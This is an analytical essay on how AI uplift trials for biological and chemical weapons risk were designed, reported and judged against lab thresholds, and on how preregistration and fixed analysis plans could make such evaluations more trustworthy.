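In OpenAI's January 2024 trial, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version with weaker safeguards. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

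OpenAI reported that none of these gains was significant after it corrected for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher running five tests needs a p-value below 0.01 on each. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts' gain in overall accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate and hid a worrying result.

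Both positions are reasonable, because correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, as in Amazon's trial. If the correction covered five tests, a trial with 25 people per arm would have about a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, down from 79%. A plan dated before the trial would have settled the argument. OpenAI's trial would have found uplift if the plan had named the experts' overall accuracy as the only primary outcome, but not if it had listed every outcome and promised to correct for them all.

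OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". That claim sets an upper limit, so it needed a non-inferiority test rather than a non-significant result. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework the month before, but the framework described risk levels in words, so readers couldn't tell from it how many points of uplift would have changed the company's assessment. The experts' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short of the threshold Amazon later used, which was 10% of the scale.

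### Anthropic's trials with non-experts

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small trial in a real laboratory, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but the trial was unlikely to detect uplift unless it was very large. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between them had to reach about 1.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and the trial had only about a 16% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help.

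Anthropic had little to lose by publishing the null result, since it was the favourable outcome. But the company wrote that the trial gave no strong evidence about uplift either way, and that the high scores suggested hands-on laboratory skill might be less of an obstacle to novices than many people believed. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger trial run through an industry body.

Anthropic also ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In one it described in March 2025, the model gave some help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year it compared people using Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both without their safeguards, with a group that had only the internet. Biodefence experts graded the plans using a detailed list of the steps involved. The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only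 group, and the Sonnet 4 group 1.70 times as high. Both groups with a model also made far fewer critical errors.

Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold uplift. Ho and Berg could not work out what this meant, because Anthropic had not stated the range of scores or published its grading scheme. The internet-only baseline was 25%, so a fivefold uplift would be a score of 125%, which would be impossible to reach if scores were capped at 100%.

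Anthropic applied its precautionary safeguards to Opus 4 even though the model scored about half the fivefold threshold. A reader who knew the threshold and the result beforehand would have predicted the opposite decision.

Multipliers are unstable in trials this small. The 2.53 multiplier implies that the Opus 4 group averaged about 63%, compared with 25% for the internet-only group. With the same Opus 4 score, the multiplier would have been 3.2 if the internet-only group had averaged 20%, and 2.1 if it had averaged 30%. With only 8 to 10 people per group, luck could plausibly shift the internet-only average by five points.

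### Anthropic's trials with biologists

For its later models, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs. In a 2025 trial, those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with only the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) reports a trial in which 33 such biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario, with or without access to various models. Those with Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the protocols fully viable.

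The multipliers fell from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.73 as the models improved, but this doesn't show that uplift fell, because the tasks differed and experts do better than novices without any help. A fixed multiplier also becomes harder to reach as the comparison group gets better. If 1 is the highest possible score, the Mythos Preview trial could not have produced a multiplier above 2.7, since the internet-only group already scored 0.37. Anthropic could equally have reported the gain in percentage points (27 for Mythos Preview, about 38 for Opus 4) or the share of the remaining gap that the model closed (43% and about 51%). These measures would need different thresholds, and a company that chose among them after seeing the data would have considerable freedom in how it presented the result.

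According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial online summary of the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic already had safeguards for that level, including filters that block dangerous answers, so a positive result had much smaller consequences for the company than it would have had two years earlier.

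### Amazon's trial

Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, is much larger than the others. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants across four types of weapon. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined when their scores were too far apart. Blinding the graders protects against a bias that preregistration can't remove, since graders who know which plans involved the model may score them differently.

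Amazon's rule for "material" uplift requires the model to improve both new plans and revised ones, so it can leave out gains like those in the chemical results. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans made with the model, and revised plans improved on some operational measures, but the verdict was still no material uplift.

An attacker needs only one way of using a model, so a rule that accepted either kind of improvement would suit a safety test better. That rule might not have changed the chemical verdict, because the improvement fell just short of the 10% threshold. But Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift could move in opposite directions, so requiring both will sometimes hide a real effect.

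Readers saw the criteria and the results at the same time, so they have to trust that the criteria came first. The paper's conclusion describes the repeat test of the safeguarded model in one sentence, without figures, so it doesn't show whether that test was large enough to detect any remaining uplift.

The table lists the main trials. In each, the comparison group had the internet but not the model.

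| Trial | Participants | Result | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 experts and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant after correction | At most a mild uplift |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot (2024) | 8 people | No uplift seen | No strong evidence either way |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | 1.70 and 2.53 times the comparison score | Could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4; added safeguards |
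| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 (2025) | Biologists with PhDs | 1.97 times the comparison score | Higher threshold not crossed, but harder to rule out |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 biologists with PhDs | 0.64 against 0.37 | Lower threshold probably crossed |
| Amazon, unreleased model (2026) | 527 non-experts | Material uplift for one of four types of weapon | Added safeguards and retested |

Ho and Berg also mention a text-based trial that Meta ran for Llama 3. Meta has not published results from its later trial for Llama 4.

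The companies sometimes used their freedom to do more than reassure people. Anthropic acted on a result below its own threshold, and Amazon reported a danger it could have withheld.

### From fixed tests to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was closer to preregistration than later versions because it relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced that approach with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

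When Anthropic made the change, it also disclosed where it had departed from the first policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one evaluation three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks the policy had named, and ran evaluations in one area that weren't designed to show the required safety margin. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out tends to make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have mattered much. Readers could recognise these as deviations only because the policy had set requirements in advance.

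By early 2026, the company had a different problem with fixed tests because its models were passing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out the next level of ability in AI research. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for that level.

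The model passed the benchmarks Anthropic had set as an early warning, but the company relied on the answers of sixteen employees to decide whether it had crossed the actual threshold, fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. This resembles outcome switching, although the threshold did not change and a model that passes the benchmarks might still be far from doing the job. The more serious problem is that the employees' answers, however honest, are a poor substitute for a test, because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

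Anthropic was at least careful about which scores it reported. It tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and, for many of the dangerous-capability tests, reported the highest score, which is the least reassuring one.

Later in February, Anthropic rewrote the policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company said it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It instead recommended that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety. It conceded that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

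The rewrite also changed what would happen at a threshold. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay a model in some situations, such as when it had a clear lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a responsible developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the changes were also meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

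### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. The company changed the threshold's wording twice in 2026, the second time seven weeks after the Mythos Preview trial.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0: the model can "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
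| 7 April 2026 | The Mythos Preview system card includes the trial with biologists |
| 26 May 2026 | Version 3.3: the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, with possible damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report: Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but do not meet the new threshold |

The change from helping to substituting makes the threshold harder to reach. A model could save an expert team months of work without replacing its most valuable member. Under the new wording, the model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

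In another respect, the threshold became easier to reach, because the damage no longer has to go far beyond that of COVID-19. So the admission in the August Risk Report, which The Next Web describes, doesn't prove that the models had met the February threshold, since they might give significant help with weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 but not a far worse one. Still, the admission is close enough to the February wording that Anthropic would have found it difficult to rule out that the models had met that threshold.

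Anthropic's one-line published explanation says it changed the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well do that, since "significantly help" is vague and a good search engine might qualify. The new wording also uses a fixed baseline, because Anthropic measures the need for a specialist against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a model could seem less dangerous every year simply because other companies' models had improved.

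The May threshold is much harder to test than the February one. A trial that compares people using a model with people using the internet can show whether the model helps. But to show that a model can replace a leading specialist, researchers would need to compare teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist. Few such specialists exist, and most would have more important work to do. The Mythos Preview trial is therefore more relevant to the February threshold, and staff have to rely more on expert judgement when deciding whether a model meets the May one.

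Crossing the threshold would not have stopped a release. In both versions, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying paths to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. Anthropic therefore had less incentive to avoid crossing the threshold than it would have had under a policy that required a pause.

Anthropic has found its threshold for automated AI research even harder to define. It clarified the wording in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July version, AI tools would not cross the threshold by keeping overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed down. Anthropic decided this because such an effect might not lead to the runaway acceleration it was worried about.

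### What outside reviewers thought

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw some non-public material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. This does not mean METR thought the risk was high. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report.

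METR did not review the biological trials. Independent reviewers examined the public evidence on weapons for Mythos 5.1, a later model, and agreed with Anthropic that it probably does not meet the new threshold. But they were uneasy about how the company reached that conclusion. Its case rested mostly on subjective assessments by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that people doing one automated biology task had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model, so the model might have scored higher with more compute.

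Anthropic gave outside groups access to a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. The reviewers thought an outside assessor should at least see all the evidence behind the decision, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had when it reviewed a recent Risk Report. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, but it did not use that power for the August report.

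In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) thought the new weapons threshold described a reasonable main scenario, but worried that it ignored dangers that don't involve replacing an expert. Zvi expects Anthropic and other leading labs to change or work around a threshold if a model that crosses it seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as if it had crossed a threshold even when it hasn't. On this view, the labs' recent decisions have mostly been sensible, but outsiders can't learn much from their thresholds about what they will do next.

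### Is changing a threshold like switching an outcome?

A drug company can turn a failed trial into a successful one by changing its primary outcome after seeing the data. Anthropic changed its threshold after a trial had shown significant uplift, and the main change made an alarming conclusion less likely. Anthropic had made a similar change a year earlier. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that came with the new safeguards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that only a few employees could steal it.

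The comparison has limits, though. A trial's primary outcome is meant to answer one question about one set of data, so researchers rarely have a good reason to change it afterwards. A safety policy has to cover models that don't exist yet, and the lab will learn things it could not have known when it wrote the policy. If Anthropic had kept a badly worded threshold just because it was written down, it might have focused on the wrong dangers.

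Anthropic also made its changes in public. Its policy requires it to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. By the COMPare team's standard, these would count as declared changes, unlike the changes in most of the trial reports the team checked.

Disclosing a change doesn't show that it was justified. By Lakens's standard, replacing "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" made the test less severe, because the same evidence is now less likely to lead to a warning. The timing is suggestive, but outsiders can't determine the motive from it or from the one-line explanation. Staff may have started reconsidering the wording before the Mythos Preview trial, or the trial may have revealed a problem with it.

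Researchers handle this problem by reporting the result under the original criterion, explaining the change, and testing the new criterion on new data. Anthropic could have judged Mythos Preview by the February wording and kept the May wording for later models. It did part of this in August, when it acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift, but it did not say whether those models would have crossed the old threshold.

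## What did advance registration change in the uplift trials that used it?

No AI company appears to have publicly registered an uplift trial, but Active Site, a research non-profit, registered a plan for the largest laboratory uplift trial so far before its participants started work. It published the results in February 2026. Two other groups studied uplift in 2025, apparently without registering a plan, so a rough comparison is possible.

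### Active Site's trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and gave participants goals but no instructions. All participants had the internet, and 77 of them also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

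The team registered its main comparison on AsPredicted before the participants began. The primary outcome was whether a person completed all three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The team also registered when an independent statistician would take numbers from a US government random-number service to assign people to groups, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups looked right. Couriers who had no part in the analysis mixed the two groups' samples, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know which participants had used a model.

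| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | P = 0.759 | Registered primary outcome |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 | Planned secondary outcome |
| Cell culture, those who completed the study | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 | Planned supporting analysis |
| Success at a typical task | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with models (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

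The team added the last analysis because so few people had completed the core tasks. It combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model and gave a probability of about 86% that AI models helped at all.

### How the abstract might have read

The published abstract gives the null result first. It then gives the cell culture result for all participants, which fell just short of significance, followed by the pooled estimate, which Hong and colleagues label post hoc.

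Without a registered primary outcome, the team could have written a very different abstract from the same data. It might have opened with the paper's findings that people with models succeeded at cell culture significantly more often (79.7% against 62.5%), did so six days sooner, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The failure to improve on the full sequence could have come later, as a sign of how hard the work was. The team could also have chosen from many other results, including success rates on the core sequence and on each task, partial success on four tasks, and the time people took. It could have calculated each of these for everyone or only for those who completed the study.

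The evidence in that imaginary abstract would have been weaker than it sounded. The P-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether models help, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, arguing that each task measures a separate skill. The simplest correction would have required a P-value below 0.0125. The six-day figure in effect counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study, so part of it comes from more people succeeding. Comparing the medians instead gives a gap of 14 days. The 22 steps aren't independent, because people who reach a late step in a task have already passed the earlier ones.

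Nobody can know whether Active Site's abstract would have led with the null result on the full workflow without the registered plan. But because of the plan, readers don't have to wonder whether the team chose its primary outcome after seeing the results. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's comparison of two uplift studies, also treats that null as the headline result.

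Hong and colleagues first registered a z-test, a standard way to compare two percentages, and later switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when few people succeed. The switch may have kept them from reporting a positive result. For cell culture among all participants, the simplest z-test gives a P-value of about 0.04, which would have counted as significant, although a common correction for small samples raises it to about 0.06. They registered the new test before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it for its effect on the result.

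Registration had less influence on the wording elsewhere. In their discussion section, Hong and colleagues write that access to models "did improve" cell culture performance, which is a stronger claim than a P-value of 0.059 supports. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also starts with the null result but soon mentions a "positive trend" and gives a best estimate that models multiply the average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4. That range matches the post hoc model's estimate for the core tasks. The interval for the registered outcome was much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. A careful reader of the paper can tell the planned analyses from the later ones, but the summary doesn't label its range as post hoc.

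### What changed after the trial began

Active Site registered its full statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before the analysts knew who was in which group. The team made several other changes during the study.

| Change | When |
|---|---|
| Easier pass mark for moving on from the warm-up task | Day 2 |
| Lower minimum yield in the DNA task | Before anyone submitted a sample |
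| Participants gain access to GPT-5 | 7 August |
| Participants gain access to Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 August, four days before the end |
| Required output in the virus task cut by 80% | After the trial, before unblinding |

The lower target for the virus task matters most because that task was part of the primary outcome. The team explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original target, and based the new one on what its own staff could achieve. It didn't yet know which participants were in which group, so it couldn't have picked a target that favoured one group. However, the paper reports the primary outcome only under the lower target, so readers can't see how many people would have met the original one.

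A registration's time stamp shows when a team filed its plan, but not what the team knew at that point. A plan filed after a trial starts is nearly as good as an earlier one if the analysts were blind to group assignment, and much worse if they weren't. Readers have to rely on Active Site's account of its blinding. The account is detailed and the team has published its analysis code, but neither comes from the registration.

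The new models also make it unclear exactly what the trial tested. Participants could use any model the three companies offered at the time, so the results describe a changing mix of models rather than a single one. This is realistic, since a real novice would also switch to a better model when it came out, but a company couldn't use the result as evidence about one particular release.

The plan was furthest off in its assumptions about success rates. Pilot simulations had led the team to expect 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. Planning around those figures would have required about 115 people per group. Only about 6% of participants succeeded. Hong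 and colleagues later estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Reviewers of a registered report might have questioned the expected success rates or asked for the larger pilot study that Hong and colleagues now suggest for future trials.

With only nine successes in total, the null result doesn't rule out a large relative improvement. The interval for the primary outcome includes a 2.6-fold improvement, and the trial was designed to detect a 2.15-fold one. The result is more informative in absolute terms, because it excludes a gain of more than about seven percentage points, and the team had planned for 21.6. The analysis plan defined the primary comparison as a difference in percentages, which supports the more reassuring absolute reading. But the ratio might matter more to someone worried about a very large number of would-be attackers,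 few of whom would succeed.

Hong and colleagues conclude in the abstract that models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This claim implies an upper limit on uplift, but the paper mentions no limit that the team set in advance. The registered test could show only that models helped. The team relies on the post hoc statistical model for what may be the most useful finding for policymakers, that average uplift on a task is probably below 2.6 times.

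### Who could have stopped publication?

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, helped fund the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The trial appears to be the larger one that Anthropic co-sponsored after its eight-person pilot. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped design or run the study.

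The funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, had a more direct role in publication. Each had one of the ten seats on an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing the paper and then authorised its release.

Somebody should check a paper like this for details that could help an attacker, and two seats out of ten is a small minority. Nothing suggests that either funder tried to influence the decision. But the labs had little reason to object, since the null result suited them. A trial that found their models tripled a novice's chance of success would be a harder test of the arrangement.

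The registration would have offered little protection if the board had refused permission, because plans on AsPredicted can stay private and the public might have found no entry to ask about. Active Site could hardly have hidden the trial itself after advertising for participants and paying 153 of them, but it could have withheld the result, because only the organisers knew how the two groups compared.

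### METR's trials with programmers

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, has measured uplift in ordinary programming. METR and Active Site aren't wholly separate, because one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors works at METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real jobs that needed doing on open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether the developers could use AI on each of the 246 jobs they completed. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

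Becker and colleagues don't mention preregistration in their paper. They say they used a fixed outcome measure, but they mean that developers defined each job before learning whether they could use AI, not that the researchers filed an analysis plan. Defining jobs first stopped developers from splitting one job into several and appearing more productive.

Without a plan, readers can't tell which analysis METR originally intended as the main one. A simple comparison of average times shows a 34% slowdown. The 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for how long developers had expected each job to take without AI, because slightly harder jobs ended up in the AI group by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so another defensible method might have given a non-significant result.

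Becker and colleagues partly compensate for this by reporting several other estimates, all of which show a slowdown. They also disclose that they assigned 25 early jobs by a different random method, which they then abandoned. Leaving those jobs out gives a slowdown of 20%.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the main result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. This resembled registration because METR had to tell 88 outsiders exactly which quantity it was going to estimate. It would have been awkward to report a different one later, or to report nothing. If METR collected the forecasts before analysing its data, they served some of the purposes of a dated plan, though the public could not look them up.

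In a post about how it communicated the slowdown, METR says it considered leading instead with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. The evidence for that finding was stronger, and METR thought it more likely to hold in other settings. The slowdown was also in tension with METR's earlier work on how quickly models were improving, and many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing fast and worried that people were unprepared. But METR decided that it should clearly report a real, measured effect, and put the slowdown in the title of its main chart.

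A registered primary outcome would have made much of that discussion unnecessary. But METR reached the same decision without one, and against its own expectations, so it is hard to believe that the team kept trying analyses until it found a slowdown. Surprising results do attract attention, though, which could have been a motive to look for one.

### A result METR didn't trust

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers disliked working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

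This kind of selection can hide much of an effect. Suppose all jobs are equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is about 17%. If developers hold back half of the jobs where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 10%, even if the remaining jobs are randomly assigned.

METR (2026) published the estimates anyway, along with the data. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The intervals for the change in time, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, both included zero. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the benefit of AI had grown. It said that the true speedup was probably larger and that it would change the study's design.

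Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains about posts claiming that the new study had found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts picked the larger of two non-significant estimates and left out the caveat. Registration wouldn't have stopped them, since it constrains only the people who run a study.

METR decided that its data were unreliable after collecting them, and its explanation supports what its staff already believed, that AI now helps developers more than the estimates suggest. The surveys make the explanation convincing, but an AI lab could use the same argument to dismiss a result it disliked. It would have helped to set a quality check in advance, as in a registered report. For example, METR could have said it would distrust the estimates if more than a fifth of developers reported holding jobs back. Publishing the estimates with a warning was a good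 substitute, because readers who disagree with METR's judgement can still use them.

### Biology questions on a computer

Eight days after Active Site's paper, a second team reported a far larger effect of models on novices in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tests. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

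*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so a headline could report the gain as a fourfold improvement or as 12 percentage points. Scale AI wrote in its summary that a model can sometimes do in hours what would otherwise take years of biology study.

Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have registered a plan, and they made several decisions that a plan could have covered. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models rather than in random order. When some participants found questions from one test online, the team stopped collecting data on that test early and gathered more on the others. It continued another test because fewer of its questions had leaked. Claude Opus 4 also became available halfway through, although only 11% of participants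 used it.

The decision to stop one test early would look suspicious if the people who made it had known which way the results were going. Zhang and colleagues report that the staff who collected the data saw no results until they had finished collecting it, and had access to the answers for only two tests, both public. As in Active Site's trial, blinding provides much of the protection that readers might attribute to registration.

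Flexible analysis is also unlikely to explain an effect this large, since even the lower end of the interval is well above one. Two problems that registration would not have addressed are better reasons for doubt: a small number of people accounted for most of the tests, and answering questions is different from doing laboratory work.

### How far can good habits replace a plan?

One registered trial and a few unregistered studies can't show the average effect of registration. The studies differed in almost everything else, including their tasks, sponsors and participants. Active Site's null result and Zhang's fourfold gain probably differ mainly because handling cells is harder to learn from a chatbot than answering questions about them. Evaluators who choose to register may also already be more careful.

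The studies are more useful for showing which results a plan could have changed. Active Site's cell culture result was close enough to the threshold that the choice of test could decide whether it was significant, and METR's slowdown was only just distinguishable from zero. Whether the researchers chose the analysis before or after seeing the data matters a great deal for these two results and much less for Zhang's.

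METR's habits served many of the purposes of a plan. It had developers define their tasks before assignment, told outsiders what it would estimate, showed alternative analyses, and published both a result it hadn't expected and one it didn't trust. But readers who know nothing about METR have to trust it on much of this. METR says that, as an independent non-profit, it can publish important results without constraints from the profit motive. An AI lab can't say that about a trial of its own model. Its staff may be just as scrupulous, as Anthropic's were when they declined to treat their small laboratory pilot as reassuring, but outsiders can't check a lab's habits the way they can check a paper against a dated plan.

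## Which parts of an AI evaluation can be fixed in advance?

Evaluators can write most of a plan before the model they will test exists. They can fix some choices exactly, such as the grader, but others only as a rule or a minimum, because nobody knows beforehand which prompt will produce a new model's best performance. The table lists the choices most likely to change a result. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

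| Choice | How it can change the result | What a plan can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Later training can add abilities or teach the model to refuse | A rule, such as "the release version, with and without safeguards" |
| Prompt | Small changes of wording can change the answers a lot | Exact text for one standard run, and a minimum effort beyond it |
| Tools | Web search or running code can turn failure into success | A minimum set |
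| Computing budget | A model may adopt a different strategy if it can work for longer | A minimum, plus a maximum when comparing models |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries | The number, and whether the average or the best counts |
| Grader | A model used as a grader can have biases, and these can change between versions | The grader, its version and its instructions |
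| Exclusions | Evaluators can count refusals as failures, retry them or drop them | An exact rule |
| Baseline | A weak comparison group exaggerates uplift, and one that secretly uses AI hides it | Who the people are, and their time and tools |
| Threshold | The same score can look reassuring or alarming | The number, and the decision that follows |

### One question, 2,430 experiments

Each of these choices multiplies the number of ways to run an evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull a later estimate towards it. The study combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the irrelevant number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of one experiment,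 and a researcher could defend any of them.

On the anchoring scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above one. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

The range somewhat exaggerates the danger. Each version used a single question, while most researchers would average over all five, and a difference between two models is a real result as well as a product of which model the researcher chose. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration. She also thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for this kind of search, because their questions and scoring are fixed.

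Benchmark scores vary with who runs the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results in a database. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the database didn't include.

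Some economists doubt that registration helps when a researcher can run an experiment in 30 seconds for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, since the cost of recruiting people helps stop psychologists from trying every version of an experiment. The economists' doubt is reasonable when anyone can rerun the test, but outsiders usually can't rerun a lab's test on an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

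### What the proposals require

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues don't require preregistration. Partly for this reason, researchers have proposed several standards since 2025. The standards differ most in how firmly they commit an evaluator.

STREAM, which covers only reporting, is among the loosest standards on this point, but McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example that is stricter than the standard. In it, a developer gives the British and American government testing institutes five conditions before running its tests, and promises to raise the model's risk rating if at least three are met. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that it beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. The model reports graded against STREAM lacked such a rule for combining results. Under the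 standard, telling a credible third party counts as registration, so the lab need not publish its conditions in advance.

Reuel and colleagues list preregistration of the design among the things evaluators should report, but their platform has no field for it. They wanted fields they could fill from published documents, so they left it to separate registries to record plans.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, requires registration. Evaluators work through six phases. In the first three, they set goals, choose methods and an analysis, and write a project plan, which they then post to a time-stamped repository. In the last three, they collect data, analyse it, and publish a final report that explains every deviation from the plan. Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". Evaluators run their pilot tests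 after registering and may adjust the analysis once they have explored the data, so the process documents changes more than it prevents them. That may suit the small teams the protocol mainly serves, but it would leave a lot of freedom to a lab that strongly preferred one result.
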